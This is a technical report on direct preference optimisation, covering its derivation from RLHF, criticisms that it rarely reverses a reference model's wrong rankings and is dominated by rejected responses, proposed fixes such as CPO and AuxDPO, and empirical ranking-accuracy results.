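# Two criticisms of direct preference optimisation, unreversed preferences and dominance by rejected responses, and whether they matter when its loss is used as a regulariser

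## How DPO works and what the two criticisms say

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has marked one response as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, with the change measured against a frozen copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were then using to steer language models towards answers people prefer.

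When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. DPO replaced most of the RLHF procedure with one loss function, the quantity that training minimises. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The makers of Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct soon adopted DPO or a variant of it. In *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 as models that still use it. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs now have the engineers to do something stronger.

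### Preferences, rewards and the reference model

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of those Rafailov and colleagues used, holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. Below, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one.

A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This number is tiny for all but very short responses, so the calculations use its logarithm. π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, which stays frozen. The reference is usually a copy of the model from the start of DPO training, typically after ordinary training on example answers. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a standard software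 implementation, also uses this copy by default.

RLHF starts from the same pairs but first uses them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, and DPO makes use of this. The Bradley-Terry model also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference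 Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when real preferences break the Bradley-Terry assumption, DPO inherits an error that increasing the size of the language model can't remove.

RLHF then trains the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from the reference. It maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model puts probability on responses that are rare under the reference. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that practitioners estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them under both models and subtracting. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is useful because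 a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

### From the objective to the loss

DPO rests on the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by β and changing its sign gives an equivalent task, which is to minimise the average of

log [ π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

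over responses sampled from π. The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that rises with reward. Its values do not add up to 1 across all responses, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that. The expression is then a KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality), so the best possible model is

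π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

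Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains involves only the two language models. DPO adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

DPO loss = −log σ(m)

m = β log [ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ]

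Each of the two terms in m is an implicit reward, defined as β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Their difference, m, is the margin, and the loss depends only on m. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.313, a margin of 3 gives 0.049, and a margin of −1 gives 1.313. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it further.

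At the start of training the two models are the same, so both ratios are 1, and both implicit rewards and the margin are 0. Since σ(0) is one half, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, on every pair, whether or not the reference model ranks that pair correctly. In a sample training log from walkinglabs' tutorial page *Training Metrics*, the loss is 0.682 and the average margin is 0.03 at step 5. By step 15 the loss is 0.599 and the average margin is 0.34.

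In the loss, β sets how much margin the model gains for a given change from the reference. To reach a margin of 1 with β at 0.1, the model has to make the ratio of chosen to rejected probability about 22,000 times what it was under the reference. With β at 1, a factor of 2.7 is enough. A large β therefore lets the loss get low while the model stays close to the reference, whereas a small β allows it to move much further. This matches RLHF, where β sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting from the reference.

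The KL penalty no longer appears in the formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, built in through the reference model. DPO training doesn't sample from the model or compute a divergence. For each pair, it uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained model and the reference model. The derivation guarantees the intended balance of reward and KL only at an exact optimum, with preferences that obey Bradley-Terry and comparisons that cover the possible responses. Real training runs don't fully meet any of these conditions, and the probabilities of all the responses outside the pair can shift without directly affecting the loss.

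### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

A positive margin means that the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is higher than it was under the reference model. The model may still give the rejected response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore use two separate measures. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

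An invented pair shows how far apart they can be. Take β = 0.1 and a reference model that has the pair the wrong way round:

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.069 |
| Rejected | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.029 |

The margin is 0.098 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.645. This pair is a success by reward accuracy but still a failure by ranking accuracy, since the rejected response remains three times as probable as the chosen one, down from eight times before.

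Chen and colleagues rearrange the margin in a way that makes the cause visible:

m = β · ( log [ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ] + c ), where c = log [ π₀(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ]

The constant c is the reference gap, which is positive whenever the reference ranks the pair wrongly. In the example, c is log 8, or 2.08. The trained model's log-ratio is still negative, at −1.10, but adding c makes the sum positive. The size of c also determines how low the loss must go before the order reverses.

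The "rewards/accuracies" figure that Hugging Face's software logs during training is reward accuracy. Reward accuracy is also the quantity that the theory supports. Wills and colleagues, who call it contextual preference accuracy, show that a predictor that minimises this kind of loss also maximises reward accuracy if it is free to take any form. They state explicitly that this does not mean that the chosen response has the higher raw probability.

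Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two measures in practice, because a deployed model draws its answers from π and not from the ratio of π to π₀. They do not propose it as a measure of a model's quality, though. Ranking accuracy also depends on response length. Longer responses have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, and the chosen response is often the longer one, so Chen and colleagues report the measure with and without a correction for length.

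Wills and colleagues also point out that both responses can lose probability while the margin grows. Suppose training had lowered the probability of the chosen response in the example from 0.01 to 0.008, and that of the rejected response from 0.08 to 0.02. The margin would be 0.116, larger than in the table, and the loss would be lower. The two responses would have lost 0.062 of probability in total, all of it to other responses that the loss does not measure. Such a fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement.

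### The two criticisms

Chen and colleagues made the first criticism in May 2024. They argued that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's incorrect preferences, and that even a mild error in the reference model can make a reversal virtually impossible. The loss can keep falling while the model's rankings stay mostly the same.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, June 2025) makes the other criticism. It argues that rejected responses dominate the loss, because driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise it, whatever happens to the chosen response. DPO may then mostly suppress rejected responses instead of promoting chosen ones as intended, and the freed probability can go to responses that appear in no comparison.

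Unreversed preferences concern which response in a pair the model ranks higher, and they occur only in pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Dominance by rejected responses concerns the responses' absolute probabilities and can arise in any pair, including one that the reference model already ranks correctly. Practitioners are familiar with the second problem. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by making dispreferred responses less likely. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls this one of the method's core issues but adds that its exact effect in practice is not well known.

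### Two senses of "regulariser"

A regulariser is a part of the training objective that limits how freely a model fits its data. The word applies to DPO in two ways, and how much the criticisms matter depends on which is meant.

The DPO loss contains its own regulariser, a reference model meant to keep the trained model near its starting point, with β setting the strength. *Rethinking DPO* lists this as one of DPO's two core objectives. Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the Chen paper and not the Cho who led *Rethinking DPO*, examines a simplified version of the loss in *Continued musing on DPO*. He points out that the loss requires almost nothing of the trained model on a pair the reference ranks wrongly, because the model only has to be no more wrong than the reference, but if the reference ranks the pair correctly, the model has to keep at least the same lead for the preferred response. He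 calls this a "weird way to regularize".

The other sense takes a whole DPO loss and adds it to the objective of a different task:

total loss = task loss + λ · DPO loss on alignment data

The task might be medical question answering or arithmetic. The alignment data is a small set of pairs illustrating behaviour that the model already shows and its developer wants to keep, such as correcting a user's mistake instead of agreeing with it. The weight λ sets how much the alignment term counts relative to the task. Developers add this term because training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour outside that task.

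Developers have used extra loss terms as regularisers before. Lambert's lecture on regularisation describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, added ordinary text prediction to the objective to repair lost performance on public language datasets. He also lists a later recipe that adds a term to DPO to keep the chosen response probable in absolute terms. In that recipe the extra term regularises DPO, whereas this report considers DPO as the extra term that regularises another objective.

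An added DPO term also differs from a KL penalty on the same prompts. The KL penalty starts at zero, its lowest value, and rises with any departure from the reference model. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 and falls as the margins widen, so it pushes the model to change from the first step, even where the aim is to preserve its behaviour.

The question is mainly whether the two flaws matter for this added term. Chen et al. and Cho et al. studied DPO as the main objective, used to teach a model preferences it did not yet have. A developer who adds a DPO loss to another task usually starts with a model that already behaves acceptably, and needs the term to keep it that way.

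## What the mathematics says about reversing a preference

How low the DPO loss on a pair must go before the order reverses depends on the reference gap c. Chen and colleagues proved the exact relation, their Theorem 4.1, from the rearranged form of the margin:

m = β · (ℓ + c), where ℓ = log [ π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ]

Here ℓ is the trained model's own log-ratio. It is positive when the model gives the chosen response the higher probability and zero when the two responses tie. The theorem holds that a model ranks a pair correctly if and only if

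DPO loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

Ranking the pair correctly means that ℓ ≥ 0. Adding c to both sides and multiplying by β, which is positive, gives m ≥ βc. The loss, −log σ(m), falls as m rises, so this holds exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). Each step also works in reverse, which proves the "only if".

### What the thresholds look like

The thresholds below are for β = 0.1. Gaps are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a gap of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

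| Reference gap c | Response the reference model favours | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Chosen, by a factor of 22,000 | 1.313 or less |
| 0 | Neither | 0.693 or less |
| 2.08 | Rejected, by a factor of 8 | 0.595 or less |
| 10 | Rejected, by a factor of 22,000 | 0.313 or less |
| 50 | Rejected, by a factor of 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 or less |

Every pair starts training with a loss of 0.693, so a pair with a negative gap starts below its threshold and a pair with a positive gap starts above it. The negative case matters when a developer uses DPO to preserve existing behaviour. The row for 2.08 is the invented pair from the earlier table, whose loss stopped at 0.645 but needed to fall to 0.595.

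Small differences between tokens can add up to a gap of 50 nats, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If two responses are each 200 tokens long, and the reference gives the rejected one's tokens probabilities that are typically 1.28 times as high, the gap is about 50 nats. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the reference log-ratio across a standard preference dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found a standard deviation of about 47 nats. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the pairs with the largest gaps in their data were much longer than the easy ones.

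The loss can fall a long way on such a pair without the preference being reversed. Suppose c is 50 and training raises ℓ from −50 to −20. The margin is then 3 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.049, yet the rejected response is still about 485 million times as probable as the chosen one. Raising ℓ by the remaining 20 nats, which would make the two responses equally probable, would lower the loss by only 0.042, compared with 0.644 for the first 30.

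The gradient on the pair shrinks at the same rate. Each nat of change in ℓ changes the loss by β · σ(−m). At the start of training, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair, whatever its gap. It falls to 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, which is where the pair with a gap of 50 would reverse. The loss curve is smooth at that point, so a nat gained just before the reversal reduces the loss by about as much as a nat gained just after it.

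A low average loss guarantees little about such pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that Markov's inequality extends their result from single pairs to a dataset. The share of pairs with a loss above a given level can't exceed the average loss divided by that level. An average loss of 0.05 therefore means that at most 16% of pairs have a loss above 0.313. For a level of 0.0067, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

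Lowering β moves the thresholds closer to the starting loss. With β at 0.01, the pair with a gap of 50 reverses at a loss of 0.474 instead of 0.0067. But ℓ still has to rise by 50 nats, and each nat now adds a tenth as much to the margin, so the higher threshold makes reversal look much easier than it is. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference's contribution as a constant offset for each example, and no choice of β removes that offset from how far ℓ has to rise.

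Theorem 4.1 is pure algebra, so it holds for any model, however it was trained, and needs no assumption about human preferences. It gives the loss at which a preference reverses, but doesn't show whether training will reach that loss. Chen and colleagues' claim that reversal can be virtually impossible therefore also depends on how low the loss gets in real training runs. In their runs, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had reversed when the validation loss was lowest.

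### How far the ideal optimum moves a pair

Whether perfect training would reverse a pair depends on how strongly people agree about it. Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If the labels in the data follow this share, the average loss on the pair is

−α · log σ(m) − (1 − α) · log σ(−m)

The first term falls as the margin grows, and the second, which comes from the raters who disagreed, rises. The two balance when σ(m) = α, so the best margin is log [ α / (1 − α) ], a finite number. Writing the margin out in terms of probabilities gives Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal model π*:

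π*(y⁺|x) / π*(y⁻|x) = [ π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

In the ideal model, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is the reference's ratio multiplied by a factor that depends only on α and β. When three raters in four prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Its logarithm is about 11 nats, so the optimum can reverse a reference gap of up to about 11 nats. If the gap is 10 nats, the chosen response becomes 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, but if the gap is 50, the rejected response is still 39 nats ahead.

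The largest log-probability gap that the ideal model can reverse is (1/β) · log [ α / (1 − α) ], where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. This limit grows with agreement and shrinks as β increases. If 90% of raters agree, it is 22 nats with β at 0.1. If 75% agree, it is 110 nats with β at 0.01 but only 1.1 nats with β at 1. If raters are evenly split, it is zero, and the ideal model keeps the reference's ranking.

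RLHF has the same optimum. Chen and colleagues also derive the formula from the RLHF objective, and the limit on reversing a preference comes from the KL penalty that both methods share. Moving probability from a response that is very likely under the reference model to one that is very unlikely incurs a large penalty. If the gap between the two probabilities is large enough, the penalty exceeds the extra reward.

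The formula assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the trained model is flexible enough to represent the optimum, and that the labels reflect the true share of raters who prefer each response. The last assumption rarely holds, since most preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority choice for each pair. Chen and colleagues warn against reading a single vote as α = 1, a value at which the best margin would be infinite.

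The usual training loss nevertheless treats each label that way. With one label per pair, the loss has only the first term, −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that as preferences approach certainty, the margin tends to infinity, the KL restraint weakens, and the model can overfit. A flexible enough model, trained for long enough on pairs with no contradictory labels, would reverse every wrongly ranked pair in its dataset, including those on which a larger group of raters would have disagreed. Developers stop training long before this, usually when the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise.

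One way to stop the margin growing without limit is identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that gives every pair a finite target. Its loss is ( m/β − 1/(2τ) )², where τ plays a similar role to β. The loss is zero when ℓ has risen by 1/(2τ) nats from its reference value, which is 5 nats if τ is 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this, the pair is still wrongly ranked at zero loss. This limit is the same however many raters agreed on the preference.

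### Two causes of an unreversed pair

A pair can still be in the wrong order after training for two reasons. If its gap is smaller than the reach, the optimum has the right order and training stopped short of it. If the gap is larger, the optimum itself has the wrong order, so even perfect training would not correct it.

If 75% of raters agree on a pair and β is 0.1, more data, a higher learning rate or more training could help when the gap is 8 nats, as long as the model doesn't overfit. When the gap is 30 nats, training closer to the optimum doesn't help. The developer would need a smaller β, a reference model that is less wrong, or a different objective.

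The second pair is also less clearly a failure than the first, which plainly falls short by DPO's own standard. By choosing β, the developer set the penalty for moving away from the reference. A model that leaves the second pair in the wrong order has balanced reward against that penalty as the objective specifies.

Chen and colleagues' theorems separate the two causes in principle, but sorting real pairs by cause requires α, which can't be determined from a single label. To estimate what ideal training would achieve, they used AlpacaFarm's validation set, which has four votes per pair. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the dissenting share to 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. At β = 0.1, this gives the pair a reach of 69 nats. But even if only 75% of all raters would prefer the chosen response, four raters will all choose it 32% of the time, and the reach should then be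 11 nats. Their estimates of how many pairs an ideal model would rank correctly are therefore probably too high, and some of the shortfall they attribute to training may be due to the objective.

### Yang et al.'s condition

Yang and colleagues arrived at the same boundary from a different question. Their paper, published in May 2026 and presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), asks when DPO is really equivalent to RLHF. They write δ_ref for the reference's log-ratio of chosen to rejected, which is −c in the notation used here, and Δr* for the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The RLHF optimum has a log-ratio of

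δ* = δ_ref + Δr*/β

If δ_ref is at or below −Δr*/β, then δ* is zero or negative, and the RLHF-optimal model doesn't favour the response people prefer. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes this never happens, and that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent where it does.

The condition is the same inequality as before. Under the Bradley-Terry model α = σ(Δr*), which rearranges to Δr* = log [ α / (1 − α) ]. Substituting this, and writing −c for δ_ref, turns their condition into

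c ≥ (1/β) · log [ α / (1 − α) ]

This describes a pair whose gap equals or exceeds the reach of the ideal optimum.

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it than Chen and colleagues did. In their account, RLHF settles at δ* while DPO keeps raising the log-ratio relative to the reference without limit, so the two methods optimise different objectives beyond the boundary. They also define an "undesirable solution space" of models that improve on the reference's log-ratio but still prefer the rejected response. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient shrinks as the log-ratio rises towards zero.

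The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only inside the boundary doesn't hold up as stated. The proof that their optima differ beyond it starts at the RLHF optimum and shows that raising the log-ratio slightly lowers the DPO loss. But the proof uses the one-label loss, −log σ(m), which falls with any increase in the log-ratio, so the same step would work on a pair well inside the boundary, where, according to the theorem, the two methods agree. If the labels instead follow the true shares, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum on both sides of the boundary. *FestDPO* (2026), a later paper that applies DPO to few-step generators, still states the equivalence with no condition beyond Bradley-Terry. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the algebra holds whatever the sign of δ*, and that RLHF also ends up preferring the rejected response in these cases. The inequality marks the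 point at which the shared optimum has the wrong order.

Their argument about fading gradients is sounder, but it describes only a slowdown, because the gradient never reaches zero. The gradient is also no weaker at the start for a pair with a large gap. It fades as the margin grows, and a pair with a large gap needs a large margin to reverse, as Theorem 4.1 already shows.

Yang and colleagues put the share of pairs beyond the boundary at 45.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. Their average value of Δr*/β was only 0.20 nats, which implies that raters prefer the chosen response about 50.5% of the time. With a value that small, the pairs that meet the condition are nearly the same as those the reference ranks wrongly. In one test with a deliberately damaged reference, 53.2% of pairs were wrongly ranked and 52.9% met the condition. Reward scores on a compressed scale would produce this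 pattern even if people agreed much more strongly. But a much larger Δr*/β would lower the share only modestly, because the gaps are so widely spread. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, a value of 11 nats would still leave roughly 37% of pairs beyond the boundary.

### The constrained objective

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

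average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · (average of ℓ over the preference pairs)

The new term rewards the model directly for giving chosen responses higher probabilities than rejected ones, with no comparison to the reference. Setting γ to zero recovers ordinary RLHF. Working back from this objective to a loss on pairs, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

CPO loss = −log σ( m − g ), where g = γ · [ 1/π₀(y⁺|x) + 1/π₀(y⁻|x) ]

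In the exact derivation, g depends on the optimal model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues replace these with the reference model's probabilities, so g is fixed and can be calculated before training. Subtracting g means the margin must be larger by g to give the same loss. At the optimum, this lengthens the reach by g/β nats. They also give a formula for the smallest γ that brings every pair in a dataset within reach.

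The size of g is a problem in practice. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴³, so 1/π₀ is about 10⁴³. With γ at 0.25, as in the main experiments, the correction would overwhelm the rest of the loss. The formula can only work with rescaled probabilities, such as a per-token average.

A stricter version, E-CPOC, replaces the added term with a rule that ℓ must be at least γ on every pair. Its loss subtracts a different correction from the margin:

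β · (1/τ) · log( 1 + e^(τ(γ + c)) )

Here τ sets how smoothly the correction is introduced. When the reference strongly favours the chosen response, the correction is close to zero and the loss is close to ordinary DPO. When the reference strongly favours the rejected response, the correction is close to β(γ + c). Subtracting this from β(ℓ + c) leaves β(ℓ − γ), which does not depend on c. On these pairs, E-CPOC therefore trains the model towards a fixed lead for the chosen response, rather than a lead measured relative to the reference.

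Both versions would reverse pairs that DPO's ideal optimum leaves unreversed, but this is an improvement only if the labels are reliable. A mistaken label, or one on which raters would have split 55 to 45, is enforced as strongly as a unanimous one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger enforcement can amplify biases in the data, and suggest a smaller γ when confidence in the labels is low. They did not test E-CPOC experimentally.

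### When the model can't fit the preferences

The optimum described so far assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), drops this assumption. A real language model has a limited number of parameters, so changing one response's probability tends to change others too. There may then be no setting of the parameters that matches the true rewards, which statisticians call misspecification.

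Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in this situation, DPO finds the implicit rewards closest to the true ones among those the model can represent. Closeness is measured by how well the implicit rewards reproduce the preference probabilities, with each type of comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can represent the true rewards exactly, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, they can determine which response wins.

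Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference has θ = 0, which makes them equally likely. Raising θ makes A more probable and B less probable, and lowering it does the opposite. The model cannot make both A and B more probable than C.

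Suppose most of the comparisons are between A and C. Raters usually prefer A, and the only way for the model to fit this is to raise θ, which pushes B down. With 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 each of the other two kinds, the results are:

| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| After DPO, mostly A against C | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
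| After DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the second row, the model prefers A to B although raters prefer B to A, and its average reward is lower than before training. Neither of the two earlier causes explains this. The calculation uses the exact minimum of the loss and labels in their true proportions, so training hasn't stopped too early. The reference gap between A and B is zero, so it doesn't exceed the reach.

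The reference in this example has A and B tied, but with a slightly different reference, the model would reverse a correct preference. In the table's second row, β = 1 and θ rises by 0.4. The DPO loss depends only on how far θ moves from its reference value, so if that value were −0.1, θ would end at 0.3. The model would start with B 1.2 times as probable as A, which is the correct order, and end with A 1.8 times as probable as B.

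RLHF with an accurate reward model wouldn't do this. Leaving the reference unchanged gives a KL divergence of zero, so the model that maximises the RLHF objective can't have a lower average reward than the reference. In the example, RLHF would lower θ and favour B. Limited models are therefore a real case in which DPO and RLHF have different optima, unlike Yang and colleagues' condition. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes a related effect, in which a restricted model extrapolates rewards wrongly to responses outside the data and so lowers the probability of preferred responses.

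Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training, then discards it. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that wouldn't change the RLHF solution. In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can represent by lowering θ, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the extra numbers can supply. The preference for A over C therefore no longer forces θ upwards. The guarantee relies on an approximation that is accurate when β is large and the model stays near the reference.

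It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. The example has one parameter for three responses, whereas a large model usually has far more parameters than training pairs, as Gopalan and colleagues note when counting AuxDPO's extra variables. A large model may therefore be able to fit nearly every pair it trains on. Reversals in the wrong direction seem more likely on pairs outside the training data, or when a developer trains only a small set of added parameters, because in both cases the model is less able to treat each pair separately.

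## What trained models show about reversed preferences

To look for reversed preferences, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in models that other developers had released, and ran DPO themselves to see which pairs changed order. Their 2024 results are still the most detailed on this question, though later papers report ranking accuracy for newer models and other datasets.

### Released models

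The survey covered open models of up to about 7 billion parameters and used 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after a correction for response length. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did no better, at 40% and 53%.

Zephyr and Tülu 2 are also available in the versions their developers had before DPO, which allows a direct comparison:

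| Model | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, length-corrected | HH-RLHF test set | HH-RLHF, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 41.5% | 54.5% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 42.1% | 54.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 41.9% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 42.1% | 53.4% | 46.1% | 51.4% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. No figure changed by more than 1.4 points. These models weren't trained on either dataset, but Zephyr also did badly on UltraFeedback, the source of its DPO training pairs. Chen and colleagues counted an UltraFeedback example as correct only if the model put all four responses in the right order. Zephyr did so 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% with the length correction, while random guessing would give 4.2%.

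The result was the opposite on one synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, where most models scored above 90% with the length correction. Models with no preference training did about as well as the others, so DPO doesn't explain the high scores.

Chen and colleagues compared the AlpacaFarm results with what a perfectly trained model would achieve. For Zephyr, their median estimate of that ideal result is 99%, or 98% with the length correction. They took the median over five values of β between 0.01 and 10 because developers don't always publish the value they used.

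Some of these estimates look too high, and AlpacaFarm's having just four votes per pair is only part of the reason. When β is 10, even near-unanimous agreement only doubles the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, so the optimum can reverse a pair only if the reference model made the rejected response at most twice as probable as the chosen one. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of pairs correctly. To reach 90%, the lowest published estimate, about half of all pairs would have to be reversed, all with gaps that small. This is hardly possible for responses dozens of tokens long. At β = 0.1, the value Zephyr's developers used, the optimum can reverse much larger gaps, so a high ideal accuracy is plausible. Zephyr probably does fall well short of its own objective's optimum, but the 57-point gap is not a reliable measure of how far.

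### What response length does to the measure

Without the length correction, most of these scores are below the 50% expected by chance, mainly because the chosen response is often longer. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The chosen response is more probable per token, but its total log-probability is −300 against −120, so the pair counts as wrongly ranked by 180 nats.

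The correction replaces the total with the average per token, which would put this pair in the right order. The effect can be large. Llama 2 7B scores 24% without the correction and 45% with it on the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers.

Neither version is clearly the right one. The model samples from the uncorrected probability, but that probability penalises a good answer for being long. The corrected score is fairer to long answers, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from it, so it may mean little in practice. The survey's main finding doesn't depend on this choice, because DPO barely changed either score.

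### The training runs

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. Each model had ordinary training on example answers, then DPO. They made five passes through the data for GPT-2 and Pythia and one for Llama 2. At intervals, they sorted 1,000 training pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model and the current model each ranked the pair correctly.

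The loss fell and the margin grew steadily in every group except the pairs that had gone from the right order to the wrong one. But the groups hardly changed in size, and most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order. The figure of under 10% reversed at the lowest held-out loss comes from the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues present in most detail, and they report the same pattern for the other models and seeds.

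Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the held-out loss had started to climb, by which point developers would normally have stopped training. In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, the held-out loss was lowest at the end of the first pass through the data.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all nine runs used the same dataset and that the analysis describes pairs the model trained on, so it supports few claims about other data. They expect the result to hold on other datasets because Theorem 4.1 does not depend on the data, but how low the loss gets could differ between datasets.

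### Which pairs resist

The pairs with the largest reference gaps have long chosen responses. In the pair with the largest gap, 458 nats, a user thanks the assistant and says they will check reviews of a VPN service. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The chosen responses in the next two pairs, with gaps of 423 and 419 nats, are a long list of bath toys and a long essay on brainwashing.

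At the best checkpoint, the average losses on these three pairs were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95. All are above the starting value of 0.693, so training had strengthened the model's preference for the rejected response. The gradient on each pair pushes towards its chosen response, so the most likely cause is updates from other pairs.

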